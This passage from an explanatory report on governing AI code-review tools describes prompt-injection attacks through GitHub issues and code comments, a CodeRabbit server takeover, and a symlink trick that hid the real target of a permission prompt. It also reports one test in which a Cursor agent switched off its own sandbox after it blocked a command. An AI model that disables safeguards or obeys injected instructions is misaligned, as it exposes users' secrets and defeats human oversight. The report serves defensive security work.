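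Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could not test whether an AI reviewer shares the blind spots of the code's author, because public records rarely show which model a product was running and nobody has a list of the faults in the reviewed changes. Using two different products may not prevent shared blind spots, since both may run the same model.

There are indirect reasons to expect language models to miss the same faults. Their errors are correlated in general, and the four review tools on c-CRAB missed many of the same problems. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also cite studies in which language models favoured their own writing, but none of this shows that a model overlooks the faults it writes. To test this, they propose planting known faults in realistic changes and comparing reviewers that run the same model, a related one and an independent one.

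Even unrelated models can make the same mistake if it is in the instructions. Suppose the written request for a change to a drug pump's software gives a dose in milligrams when it should be in micrograms. The agent writes code for milligrams and a test that expects milligrams. The AI reviewer checks the code against the same request and finds no error. Rahman and colleagues warn that an AI-generated test may also repeat a mistaken assumption in the code. A person who knows the correct dose has the best chance of catching the mistake.

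### What makes a human check real

Aviation regulators excuse a tool from qualification only if somebody independently verifies its output. Verification takes more than clicking "approve": the reviewer needs to read the code before the tool's comments, have enough time, understand the software and be able to refuse the change. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

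Tufano and colleagues recommend that people finish their own review before using the AI's. They did not test this, but *Trusting the Tool* cites research on other AI-assisted decisions in which people relied on the AI less if they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. In the usual set-up, however, the AI's comments are often there before a person starts reviewing. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that Codex typically posted its first review 2.6 minutes after a change opened, and Copilot after 17.7 minutes.

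A team can instead set the tool to run only on request, and request it after the human review. One WirelessCar developer proposed something similar, looking for issues alone and then asking the AI whether there were any more. This order won't save the reviewer time, but the experiment found no time savings from the tool anyway. Alternatively, the author can run the tool and fix the code before asking a colleague to review it. The colleague then sees no AI comments, but may still review less carefully if they know the tool has passed the change. Tufano and colleagues leave the effect of such pre-checks to future research.

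Reviewers need time to read code carefully. Unaided developers in the Tufano experiment spent an average of 42 minutes on programs of about 250 lines and still found only half the planted issues. At WirelessCar, an engineer described spending 15 minutes reviewing code that a colleague had taken two weeks to write. Most of the evidence on time pressure comes from other fields. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), for example, bases its discussion on a study of pathologists. Agarwal and colleagues cite code review research showing that a change's size affects how many defects reviewers find, which supports keeping changes small.

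Managers should also be careful about assuming that the tool has freed up time. In the *Level Up!* survey, developers who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty with the volume of reviews. Overloaded developers may be more likely to turn to AI, but the survey showed no sign that AI had eased their workload.

Competence is harder to measure than seniority. In the Tufano experiment, more experienced developers were more confident, but years of programming had no detectable effect on whether they found a planted issue. The researchers had chosen programs that needed no specialist knowledge, so this doesn't mean that any programmer could review the pump. A reviewer who doesn't know how the alarms depend on the dosing code cannot notice that a change has broken them. People may also lose the skill of finding faults if they stop practising. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*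 bases this concern on Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which is about industrial operators, so applying it to programmers is an analogy.

None of these studies tested whether giving reviewers the authority to refuse a change improves the result. The closest evidence is the survey by Rahman and colleagues, in which many practitioners said they would block an uncertain change, and 29.3% said that unclear ownership would make them pause an AI-written one. The survey doesn't show whether a manager would overrule them the day before a release. The argument for authority is mostly common sense, because a reviewer who finds a fault but cannot stop the merge can only comment on it. On the pump, a reviewer should be able to refuse a change simply because they don't understand the code.

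A team can test its human reviewers by planting past bugs that its AI reviewer missed. The dashboard team might reasonably accept a poor score, but the pump team should not release anything until it has found the cause.

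## What should the tool be unable to read, run or send?

To write comments, an advisory reviewer needs a key to the repository, a computer to run on and a connection to a language model. Anyone who takes control of the tool can use these too, so it also can't be called low-risk on the assumption that it can only comment.

The harm an AI review tool can cause depends on what it can access, which may be far more than the code it reviews. Suppose a company has a sales dashboard and also makes an infusion pump. A missed bug in the dashboard would cost the company a few thousand dollars. But if the dashboard's review tool holds a key that can edit every repository in the company, someone who steals the key through the dashboard can alter the pump's software.

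### A commenting service that could edit its customers' code

CodeRabbit is a commercial service that uses AI to review code changes and posts its findings as a comment. In *How We Exploited CodeRabbit*, Amiet (2025) describes taking control of one of the service's production servers by submitting a change for review. Amiet works for Kudelski Security, which looks for such weaknesses and reports them to the affected companies.

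CodeRabbit runs conventional static analysers as well as a language model. One of them, RuboCop, can load extra code named in its settings file. CodeRabbit took this file from the change under review, so whoever submitted a change could choose code for CodeRabbit's server to run. The company had a sandbox, an isolated environment for running such code, but RuboCop ran outside it.

Amiet's code read the server's environment variables, which are settings passed to programs when they start, and sent them to an outside machine. They included a database password, keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and the private key that identified CodeRabbit to GitHub. Customers had given CodeRabbit permission to change their code as well as read it, so an attacker with the private key could have copied their private repositories or planted malware in their public ones. CodeRabbit's website mentioned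 a million repositories, though some were probably on sites other than GitHub. Amiet tried the key on only a couple of installations, to avoid disrupting the service. Amiet also used CodeRabbit's access to its own code to list the company's private repositories.

Amiet's attack worked without fooling the language model. According to a passage from the post that a Hacker News reader copied, CodeRabbit correctly warned that the malicious change posed a critical security risk, while its server ran the code anyway. A better model would not have prevented this, because the model did not control what RuboCop loaded.

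CodeRabbit disabled RuboCop and replaced the exposed keys within hours, and later moved RuboCop into the sandbox. The company says Kudelski's report let it fix the flaw before anyone could exploit it maliciously. Qodo Merge, a competing AI reviewer, had a similar problem. Amiet (2026), in *How We Exploited Qodo*, reports getting into its production server and obtaining a cloud key with administrator rights.

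### Prompt injection

An attacker can also use prompt injection, which means placing text in material the model reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. A language model receives its prompt, the code and the change's description as one sequence of text, and nothing in that sequence reliably separates the team's instructions from text the model should only examine. If a comment in the code tells the model to find a password and include it in its answer, a well-trained model may ignore the comment, but nobody can guarantee that it always will.

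An attacker can steal data this way only if the tool reads text the attacker wrote, can access secrets, and can send them out. Microsoft (2026) advises treating any AI workflow that processes untrusted GitHub content as high-risk if it can also access secrets, read files, or communicate externally.

A team can prevent the theft by removing any one of these conditions, but it can't remove the untrusted text, because a review tool's job is to read what other people have written. Even if only employees can propose changes, outsiders' text still arrives in linked bug reports and borrowed code. The team also can't entirely stop the tool from sending information out, because it has to post comments, and anyone can read those on a public repository.

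The team should focus on keeping secrets away from the tool when the repository is public. If the repository is private, the code itself may be secret and the tool has to read it, so the team also needs to control where the tool can send data.

The security company Novee demonstrated attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at the Black Hat conference in August 2026 (Underhill, 2026, *Black Hat 2026*). These agents do more than review code, but a team can use them as reviewers. The attacks started from a GitHub issue, which is a bug report or request that anyone can post on a public project.

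SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* summarises findings that hidden instructions in an issue could make Anthropic's Claude Code run an attacker's code on the server that handles a project's automation, exposing access keys. A later flaw could make Claude Code leak data in requests to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, where the researchers controlled a repository. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* notes that Hugging Face was an allowed domain. A list of permitted sites offers weak protection if anybody can open an account on one of them.

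Google's Gemini CLI ran code before its sandbox had started and could read the credentials of the program that launched it. The flaw received 10 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. OpenAI's Codex ran more than once in a workflow that looked for duplicate issues, so an attacker could use one run to leave a malicious file containing instructions that the next run would follow.

All three vendors have issued fixes, and no widespread exploitation had been confirmed at the time of disclosure. However, Novee found similar set-ups in more than 100 public repositories, and a vendor's patch may not repair a project that gives its agent too much access.

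Microsoft began its own research after seeing attempted prompt injections in public repositories. It found that Claude Code's GitHub integration could hide secrets from the commands it ran but not from its separate file-reading tool, which could obtain the key to Anthropic's models. Anthropic blocked this access in version 2.1.128.

### Why a permission prompt is not enough

Many coding tools ask the developer before they do anything risky. *GhostApproval*, published by the security company Wiz in July 2026, shows how this can fail. Wiz made a repository with what looked like an ordinary settings file but was a symbolic link, a file that points to another file. The link led to a sensitive file elsewhere on the developer's computer, such as the list of keys that allow remote login. The project included instructions for the AI to add a line to the "settings".

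Six products followed the link: Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf. Claude Code's written reasoning identified the real file, but the prompt shown to the developer named only the harmless one. Windsurf changed the file before displaying its "Accept" and "Reject" buttons, and Augment did not ask for approval.

Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the problem. Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the report but had not announced a fix when Wiz published its findings. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

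Anthropic rejected the report, saying the developer had agreed to trust the folder and then approved the edit. It later told Wiz that it had already added a warning about such links in version 2.1.32, nine days before the report. That is hard to reconcile with Wiz's list, which includes the later version 2.1.42 as affected. Wiz agrees that versions from 2.1.173 onwards warn the developer.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a developer working on a familiar project, but it does not apply to code review. A team reviews a change to find out whether to trust it, so nobody can sensibly vouch for its contents beforehand.

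Developers may not give these prompts much thought. Gal Weizman of Forever Security, who found ways out of the web browsers built into five AI coding products, said that refusing to trust a project makes the tool unusable, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'" (Help Net Security, *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, 2026). In one of Forever's tests, Cursor's sandbox blocked a command, and the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the attacker's page had told it to. Cursor has since patched the flaw behind that test. A limit that the agent can turn off doesn't count as an operational boundary, because it works only if the model leaves it on.

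### Tools that leak or attack by themselves

CodeAudit AI, an AI review extension for Microsoft's code editor VS Code, uploaded text that developers pasted to its own server without the malicious input that the previous cases needed. Natalie Zargarov of the internet company Akamai found that this happened whenever a developer pasted more than about 50 characters, even if the developer had not asked for a review. The extension also sent the project's structure and repository address, and kept a log on the developer's machine of code that the developer had typed, pasted or deleted.

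The extension sent all this over an unencrypted connection, so someone else on the network could have read it. Zargarov acknowledges that some of the collection may support legitimate features, such as checking code for similarity, and does not mention a fix or any known interception. If a review tool runs on a server and receives only the proposed change, it never receives a password that a developer pasted into a file and deleted a minute later, but the developer gets no feedback until the change is ready to upload.

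On 29 October 2026, an attacker put a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the extension marketplace of Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* traces the attack to a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Fireworks exposed the key, which gave read-only access to recordings of developers' sessions with coding agents, mostly from 2025. Some recordings contained working credentials, which let the attacker into Cursor's internal tools. The attacker used another stolen credential to publish the tampered extension.

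The tampered copy stayed there for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), the copy ran as soon as the editor loaded it. It sent the attacker details of the machine, including the names (but not the values) of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials. It also tried to set up permanent remote login access. Cursor says this could not have worked on most Mac and Windows machines, because turning on remote login needs administrator rights that the extension lacked.

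Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that a malicious extension posing as Claude Code was distributed through Cursor and tried to install an SSH backdoor, but that Anthropic's own systems were not breached. Even a careful developer could not have identified the tampered copy by its publisher, because the marketplace offered it as an update to the genuine extension. Cursor removed the extension, replaced its keys and rebuilt the marketplace. Users had to do more than uninstall the extension, because its scripts kept running afterwards.

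### Keys and secrets

A commenting reviewer needs permission to read one repository and to post comments on its changes. CodeRabbit's permission to write code went beyond that. GitHub treats these as separate permissions and refuses any request that exceeds them, so the limit holds even if an attacker controls the model completely. It costs little in usefulness. The tool can no longer push a repair to the repository, but it can still suggest one for the author to apply. (Permission to approve or merge is a separate matter for the tool's specification.)

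Read-only access can still do damage, as Cursor's stolen recordings show, so the key should cover as little as possible and expire soon after the review. Wiz followed two keys that thieves had stolen through AI developer platforms in autumn 2026. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that somebody tested each key after about 30 minutes but did not start using it heavily until days later. One key was then used to make about 800,000 requests to AI models in 30 hours, and the other 1.7 million in 13 hours. At list prices, the two victims' bills came to more than $100,000. Keys that expired after an hour would still have worked in the thieves' first test, but would have stopped working before the heavy use began.

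Short-lived access tokens don't help if an attacker can generate new ones. CodeRabbit's access tokens for GitHub lasted at most ten minutes, but the private key that generated them was on the same server. A team should keep the private key on a separate machine that issues a temporary token for each review. That machine takes some work to set up and maintain, and a review that outlasts its token will fail.

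The review environment should contain no other secrets. Microsoft's finding about Claude Code suggests that keeping a secret out of the environment is safer than hiding it from some of the tools. The reviewer needs a key to use a paid language model, but a small program outside the environment can add the key when it forwards the reviewer's requests.

These limits prevent the reviewer from testing a change against the real database or a live cloud account. The dashboard team could give it a copy of the database filled with invented orders, which would expose many faults but not those that appear only with oddities in the real data.

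### Where the tool runs and what it can contact

Forbidding the reviewer to run any code would probably make it find fewer faults, as OpenAI's experience with its own reviewer suggests. A team can instead isolate the review by running it on a temporary virtual machine or in a locked-down container, with software outside that environment controlling which files and devices the reviewer can reach.

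Several of the products that failed already had a sandbox, so the details of how it is set up matter. Every helper program, including the conventional analysers, has to run inside it, or the team repeats CodeRabbit's mistake. The sandbox has to be running before the tool opens any file from the change, which Gemini CLI failed to ensure. The agent must be unable to switch it off. The team should also delete the whole environment after each run so that one review cannot leave a file for the next, as happened with Codex. Starting afresh makes reviews slower and more expensive because the tool has to download and build the project every time. The tool will also have no record of earlier reviews unless the team gives it notes that somebody has checked.

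The simplest network rule is to block everything except the connection to the model. A firewall outside the sandbox can enforce this. Because the reviewer can't reach GitHub, it writes its findings to a file, and a separate program posts them. That program can also limit the length of comments and reject any that contain anything that looks like a key.

Blocking only unfamiliar websites would be weaker, because stolen data can also leave through trusted ones. On 18 May 2026, attackers published a tampered version of Nx Console, an editor extension with over 2.2 million installations. StepSecurity's analysis found that it stole credentials and sent them out through ordinary encrypted web traffic, GitHub's own interface, and DNS, the system that looks up the addresses of websites. A firewall that allowed GitHub and did not filter DNS would have blocked only one of these three routes.

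Strict network limits make the reviewer less useful. It can't read the latest documentation for a library, check for newly reported security holes in it, or download a missing package. The team can offset much of this by keeping its own copies of the packages and documentation it uses, but someone has to keep them up to date.

### Settings and updates

The tool should take its settings from the main version of the repository, which people have already reviewed, rather than from the proposed change. Claude Code, like CodeRabbit, got this wrong. Security researchers at Check Point found three flaws in it involving settings files stored in a repository. ITPro's *Claude Code flaws left AI tool wide open to hackers* reports that such a file could run commands on the developer's computer, or send the developer's access key to an attacker by redirecting the tool's traffic.

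Anthropic has fixed all three vulnerabilities. *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution*, an advisory from ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cybersecurity response team, relays the researchers' warning that just opening an untrusted project is now a risk. AI code reviewers are exposed to this risk because they routinely open untrusted projects.

To enforce the rule, the script that starts the review can copy the settings from the main version into the sandbox and ignore any that come with the change. Programmers then can't see the effect of a new setting until it is merged, which is a nuisance when they are adjusting the reviewer. Teams that use Copilot can't apply the rule fully, since Copilot reads its instruction files from the author's branch. That gap is less dangerous than the one at CodeRabbit, because a written instruction can distort the review but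 can't by itself load code onto the server.

Updates are harder because installing them too soon or too late is risky. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, recommends using proven versions, releasing updates in stages or waiting through a short review period, while keeping a fast route for urgent security patches. A team that waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided the tampered Claude Code extension, which was available for only 11 hours. But ThaiCERT strongly urges developers to update, and a team that never did would still have the flaws that Check Point and Microsoft found.

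The team can enforce the delay by installing tools only from an internal store, where someone has to release each new version. That person also has to decide which updates deserve the fast route. They should check an urgent patch against the vendor's own security notice, since an attacker can call a malicious update urgent too. This limit adds work and means the team gets better models and features later. The delay also gives the team time to rerun its saved set of faulty changes on the new version, which it should do even without a delay.

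The vendor of a hosted reviewer updates it on its own servers, and the customer may have no way to refuse an update. The best the customer can do is limit the permissions on the key it gives the vendor.

### What the vendor keeps

Once code leaves the company, the team has to rely on the vendor's settings and contract to control how long the vendor keeps it, whether the vendor trains models on it, and which other companies receive it.

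The recordings stolen from Cursor were mostly from the previous year, which shows why old data matters. According to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, they came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor could use their data for training. Users who had turned it on were not affected. Fewer than 0.01% of customers had credentials exposed, but that was enough for the attacker to go further.

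The breach at Fireworks also affected companies that had nothing to do with the extension. Inc. Russia reports that Uber was notifying nearly 150,000 drivers about stolen personal data, and that Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, said less than 1% of its customers' workspaces were affected. A team therefore needs to ask about the vendor's suppliers as well as the vendor. CodeRabbit's list of questions for customers to ask any review vendor covers suppliers, including how much notice the vendor gives before adding one.

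A team should choose the shortest retention period on offer and opt out of training, although this makes it harder for the vendor to investigate a bad review and may stop the tool from learning from the team's past responses. Running a model on the company's own servers avoids the vendor, but requires expensive hardware and may mean using a weaker model. The dashboard team probably doesn't need to go that far. It should still keep passwords out of its code so that the vendor never receives them and can't leak them.

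### What remains possible

Even if the dashboard team applies all these limits, an attacker who gets text into a change can still influence the review. The tool might overlook a planted fault or fill the page with false alarms that distract from it. A person has a chance to notice if the tool is only advisory, but the danger is greater if the tool can approve the change.

Sandboxes also have flaws, which is a reason to keep secrets out of even those that seem secure. A breach at the vendor can still expose the code it is processing at the time. An attacker who can open changes freely can also make the team pay for thousands of pointless reviews, although a spending cap and a rule against automatically reviewing strangers' changes would limit the cost.

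Limiting the tool's access can't protect a developer who acts on its comments. An injected instruction might lead the tool to recommend a malicious package or suggest a command "to reproduce the bug". The tool lacks the access that would make running the command useful to an attacker, but a developer who pastes it into a terminal runs it on a machine that may hold keys to everything the team has kept from the tool.

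## What should the specification of a low-risk reviewer say?

Limits on access contain the damage a reviewer can do. They leave open what the team uses the tool for, who looks after it and what happens when it breaks, so the team should settle these points in writing. For the sales dashboard, one page is enough:

| Line | Specification of the dashboard's reviewer |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Point out likely bugs and security holes to the human reviewer. It replaces no human review and no test. |
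| Scope | The dashboard repository only: Python, JavaScript and SQL files. People alone review dependency files and the reviewer's own instructions. |
| Output | Comments on specific lines, each with a severity and a reason, and one summary. |
| Powers | It cannot approve, block or merge. Every merge needs approval from a person other than the author. |
| Owner | One named developer, with a named deputy. |
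| Failure | The change goes ahead with human review and tests, marked "no AI review". |
| Limits | Ten comments per review, one review per change unless someone asks for another, and $200 a month. |
| Logs | For each review: the date, the change, the settings, the comments and what the author did about them. Kept for a year. |
| Off switch | The owner or deputy can turn it off in the repository's settings, and merging continues without it. |
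| Reassessment | After a new model, a new power, a new use for the dashboard's figures or a serious miss, and once a year regardless. |

The purpose line matters most because it also records what the team does not rely on the tool for. The safety standards require much more evidence for a tool once people use it to skip a check. If the dashboard's developers stop reading changes in full, they are no longer using the tool as their specification describes, and anyone on the team can point that out.

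The scope has to account for files the product skips. GitHub excludes log files, SVG images and dependency files from Copilot's reviews. A dependency file lists the outside packages a program uses, so a one-line edit to it can bring in malicious code. If Copilot leaves no comments on a change that includes such an edit, the author may wrongly assume that it checked the edit and found no problems.

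Severities and reasons let a reader check a comment quickly. Since September 2026, every Copilot review has also included an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, even where Copilot isn't allowed to approve it. The dashboard team didn't ask for this assessment, and it doesn't count towards the merge rules, but a busy colleague might rely on it and only skim the change.

The specification's line on powers needs both of its sentences, because denying the tool the power to approve doesn't make a person review anything. The repository needs its own rule requiring a human approval, and CodeRabbit advises its customers to set one.

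The specification should name an owner who reads the vendor's announcements, checks the bill and hears complaints. On a small team this might take an hour a month, but nobody will do it unless a specific person is named.

When an advisory tool fails, the team can carry on, since the human review and the tests still happen. The failure should be marked on the change, because a crashed review and a clean one can both leave no comments. Partial failures are easier to overlook. If the GitHub service that runs Copilot's deeper analysis is down, Copilot still posts a review, but without the context of the whole repository. The log should record such partial failures when the product reveals them.

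The spending limit is based on the tool's value, which is about $7,500 a year for the dashboard in the invented figures used earlier. Anthropic gives an average price of $15–25 per review, so at $20 each, 375 reviews would use up the benefit. GitHub estimates $0.25–5 for a Copilot review at the default level of effort, plus server time. Reviewing every upload multiplies the cost, so the page allows one review per change, though code the author adds later then gets no AI review.

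When a fault reaches users, the team can use the logs to find out whether the reviewer missed it, never ran, or reported it to an author who ignored the comment. Each of these problems needs a different fix.

An off switch is useless if turning the tool off stops work, which would happen if the merge rules required the tool's review. Turning the tool off also may not undo what it has already done. For example, a team that turns off CodeRabbit's approvals has to dismiss the approvals CodeRabbit has already given on open changes.

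An annual review alone would miss most of the events that matter. For example, if the company starts ordering stock automatically from the dashboard's figures, any error the reviewer misses immediately has more serious consequences, even though the reviewer hasn't changed. GitLab's *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026) recommends revisiting such rules every release cycle, because new models and tools mean that old questions have to be reconsidered. GitLab competes with GitHub and sells an AI assistant called Duo. For the dashboard, a yearly review and a list of events that trigger an extra one should be enough.

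### What vendors set by default

The main products already meet much of this specification when a team first installs them:

| Reviewer | Does its review count towards required approvals? | What happens when a review fails? |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | No by default; yes if administrators turn approvals on | Copilot posts a more limited review if its deeper analysis fails |
| Anthropic Code Review | No, and it has no approval setting | The merge can go ahead, and the review does not restart by itself |
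| CodeRabbit | No by default; yes once Automatic Approvals is on | CodeRabbit withholds approval |
| GitLab Duo Code Review | No; it only comments | Duo retries a large change with less context, then shows an error |

The GitLab row describes the simpler of GitLab's two review features, which sends a language model the change and the original contents of the edited files. If that fails, GitLab retries without the original contents and warns that the comments may be less specific. *Support request for changes and approvals with Duo Code Review*, a proposal on GitLab's public tracker, would let Duo approve changes, with a setting for whether its approval counts.

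A tool without the power to block can still hold up a merge, because some teams forbid merging until somebody has resolved every discussion on a change. According to GitLab's *MR Code review*, a request filed on the same tracker, Duo's comments then stop a merge just as a colleague's would. GitHub writes that Copilot's comments behave like human ones, so the rule would probably have the same effect there. The dashboard team should either drop the rule or accept that its reviewer can block merges.

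Turning on one option can also have effects that aren't obvious from its name. When CodeRabbit's Automatic Approvals is on, the author of a change can by default type a command to make CodeRabbit approve it, even if CodeRabbit hasn't finished reviewing the latest code. A separate setting prevents authors from doing this. The specification should therefore record the individual settings, because "CodeRabbit, standard configuration" could describe a tool that only gives advice or one that can also approve changes.

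### Are written limits just paperwork?

A language model can ignore its instructions, so a limit that exists only in the prompt does not reliably restrain it. Most of the dashboard's limits can be enforced outside the prompt.

A limit in the specification is enforced if something outside the model stops the model from breaking it, and otherwise it is only a request. GitHub enforces the limit on approvals by refusing when the model tries to approve a change without permission. A limit of ten comments may not be enforced, because an eleventh may still appear. A cap on trivial remarks in REVIEW.md, the instruction file for Anthropic's reviewer, is also a request. The same product does enforce its monthly spending cap. Once the organisation reaches it, reviews stop until the next billing period or until an administrator raises the cap.

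Teams can often replace a request in the prompt, such as "Do not read the payroll folder", with an enforced limit. GitHub (2026) announced in June that Copilot's reviewer now respects content exclusions, which administrators set by file path outside the prompt. However, GitHub warns that a code editor may still pass on information from an excluded file indirectly. A team that runs its own reviewer can also enforce the comment limit by having the posting program post only the ten most severe comments and save the rest in the log.

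Who can change a limit also matters. GitLab uses only the default branch's copy of the rules that exempt changes from automatic review, so an author can't escape review by editing those rules in the same change. Copilot's instruction files lack this protection.

A setting may not be enforced even if it appears to be. Administrators can set each of a GitLab agent's tools to "Always Deny", which, according to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, hides the tool from the agent completely. But in July 2026, a self-hosted copy of that page stated that GitLab did not enforce these rules for jobs on CI servers, and named Duo's code review as an example. The public page now says the rules cover such automated jobs too. A team can test its own version by telling the reviewer to do something forbidden in a test repository and seeing whether it succeeds.

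Some instructions in the specification can be requests to the model rather than enforced limits. For example, if the dashboard's reviewer posts twelve comments instead of ten, the result is mild annoyance. The owner should mark each line as enforced or requested, and check that ignoring a requested line would do no real harm.

The objection is stronger against the lines addressed to people, because no setting can make a colleague read the code. The purpose line works only if the team takes it seriously, and a manager who praises fast approvals will undo it.

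### What the pump's developers would need

The infusion pump's team could use nearly the same page if engineers still searched every change in full. Suppose instead that they want to stop checking units by eye because the reviewer does it. They now rely on the tool, and the specification has to support that reliance:

| Line | Compared with the dashboard | Specification of the pump's reviewer |
|---|---|---|
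| Purpose | Stricter | Report every call to a dosing function that passes a quantity in the wrong unit. Engineers rely on it for nothing else. |
| Scope | Stricter | C files in the dosing and alarm modules, in changes of up to 400 lines. Engineers check units by hand in anything larger. |
| Failure | Reversed | No merge until the review finishes or an engineer has checked the units by hand. |
| Limits | Stricter | No cap on comments about units, and no spending cap that can cancel a review. |
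| Logs | Stricter | The exact version, prompt and full output, for as long as the pump is in service. |
| Off switch | Stricter | Turning the tool off brings back the manual check. |
| Reassessment | Stricter | Before any change to the model, prompt, settings or unit conventions takes effect. |
| Operational requirements | New | A miss rate below 1%, shown with 95% confidence, and at most one false alarm per ten changes. |
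| Fixed version | New | One model, prompt and set of tools, which only the owner can replace. |
| Known failure modes | New | A list of the situations in which the tool misses wrong units, with another check for each. |
| Validation suite | New | At least 299 different planted unit errors, all of which the tool must find, and clean changes to count false alarms. |
| Retesting | New | The whole suite again after each change to the tool. |

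The reviewer's output and powers can stay as they are, since an engineer still approves every change. The owner needs to know the dosing code well enough to judge the test results.

Much of the added work comes from making the purpose testable. No result could show that the dashboard's reviewer had failed to "point out likely bugs", because nobody defined how many it should find. The pump's requirement can fail, and a single miss in 299 trials is enough. (A conventional static analyser may well do this narrow job better, and the team should try one first.)

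The line on failure reverses here because the usual human check is no longer there. Anthropic's tool returns a neutral result after a crash, which suits the dashboard but would be dangerous for the pump unless the pump team's own CI required proof of a completed review.

The list of failure modes would come from testing and from published results. For example, misleading code comments sometimes cause AI reviewers to make mistakes, so the test suite should include functions whose comments state the wrong unit. If the tool fails on these, the engineers have to keep checking such functions themselves, or they can't use the tool for the job.

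Requiring a fixed version may rule out some products. GitHub chooses the mix of models behind Copilot's reviews and doesn't let customers switch models. GitLab lets a group's owner select the model for Duo, and customers can also connect a model they have validated themselves and set a sensitive job to use it. That is closer to what the pump needs, although the team would still have to control the prompt and GitLab's own updates.

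Retesting has a parallel in medical regulation. The FDA expects manufacturers to keep production software in a "validated state" throughout its life, revalidating it in proportion to the risk.

### Testing a new version

Suppose a team tests its old and new models on 200 planted faults. The old model finds 140 (70%) and the new one finds 124 (62%). The new model seems worse, but the eight-point drop might be due to chance.

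The obvious calculation treats the results as two separate samples. Across both models the detection rate is 66%, so the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.66 × 0.34 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.047

or 4.7 points. Dividing the drop by this gives *z* = 8/4.7 ≈ 1.7. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 9% of the time, so the drop doesn't meet the usual 5% standard.

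This calculation does not account for both models having reviewed the same faults. Some faults are easy for both models and others are hard for both, and neither kind helps show which model is better. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two models question by question, because this cancels out the difficulty they share.

When each result is simply right or wrong, McNemar's test makes this comparison. It uses only the cases on which the models disagree. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) calls these "fixes", where only the new method is right, and "breaks", where only the old one is. With *b* breaks and *f* fixes, the approximate test is

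*z* = (*b* − *f*) / √(*b* + *f*)

Here there must be 16 more breaks than fixes, but the totals don't reveal how many there are of each. Two possibilities give very different answers:

| | Both find | Breaks | Fixes | Both miss | *z* | Chance of a gap this large if the models are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The models mostly agree | 120 | 20 | 4 | 56 | 3.3 | about 0.2% |
| The models often disagree | 92 | 48 | 32 | 28 | 1.8 | about 9% |

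The new model is almost certainly worse on faults like these in the first row, but in the second the team still can't tell. If the two models' results were unrelated, they would disagree on about 90 faults and *z* would be back at 1.7. Successive versions from one vendor probably agree often, so the fault-by-fault test will usually be more sensitive.

A paired test also needs fewer faults. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that the paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as the unpaired formula gave (the median ratio was 2.15). By the same method, if two reviewers disagree on 12% of faults, as in the first row, the team needs about 140 faults to have an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point drop. With separate samples, it would need about 550 for each model.

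Developers may find the list of breaks more useful than the statistics, because they can check whether the 20 faults that only the old model found have something in common. Assorted logic errors would suggest that the new model is generally weaker, but if most of the faults are missing permission checks, the team knows that people now have to look for those.

Some disagreements are noise between runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. The team can do the same by running the old reviewer twice. If the two runs differ "significantly", something is probably wrong with the test.

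Repeating each review and averaging the results reduces the noise, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that combining averaging with pairing can make much smaller differences detectable. Further runs soon add little. In Miller's worked example for a single model, a second run cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller advises against lowering a model's randomness setting just to get steadier scores, since this changes the behaviour being tested.

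The team should plant different faults, or count each family of similar ones as a group, because twenty copies of one mistake are not twenty independent faults. On one reading test whose questions came in groups, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the figure calculated as if the questions were independent.

The right response to a confirmed drop depends on the repository. With 50 serious faults a year, the dashboard's reviewer would miss four more than before. At the earlier estimate of $450 for each lost warning, that would cost roughly $1,800 a year. The team might reasonably keep the new model if it raised fewer false alarms. The full test could cost more than the missed faults, since 200 reviews at Anthropic's average price come to $3,000–5,000. Testing on 30 saved faults would cost $450–750 and still reveal a very large drop, though not one of eight points.

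The pump team can't treat "no clear drop" as a pass, because a small test will often miss a real drop. Suppose that, out of 200 faults, the new model misses five that the old one caught and catches five that the old one missed. Both catch the same number, but the 95% margin of error on the difference is about three percentage points either way, and the pump's reviewer may miss only 1% of unit errors. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 1,900 faults at the same rate of disagreement. It is simpler to make the new version meet the original requirement too, by finding all 299 unit errors. Until it does, the engineers stay on the old version or go back to checking units by hand.

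## When can a tool approve changes without a person?

The specifications for the dashboard and the pump both require a person to approve every merge. Meta has dropped that rule for a large class of changes, using a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review). In May 2026, Adams and colleagues described how RADAR works and what happened when Meta used it at scale.

RADAR runs each change through a series of filters that pick out edits unlikely to do harm. A change that fails any filter goes to a human reviewer as usual.

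### How RADAR chooses its changes

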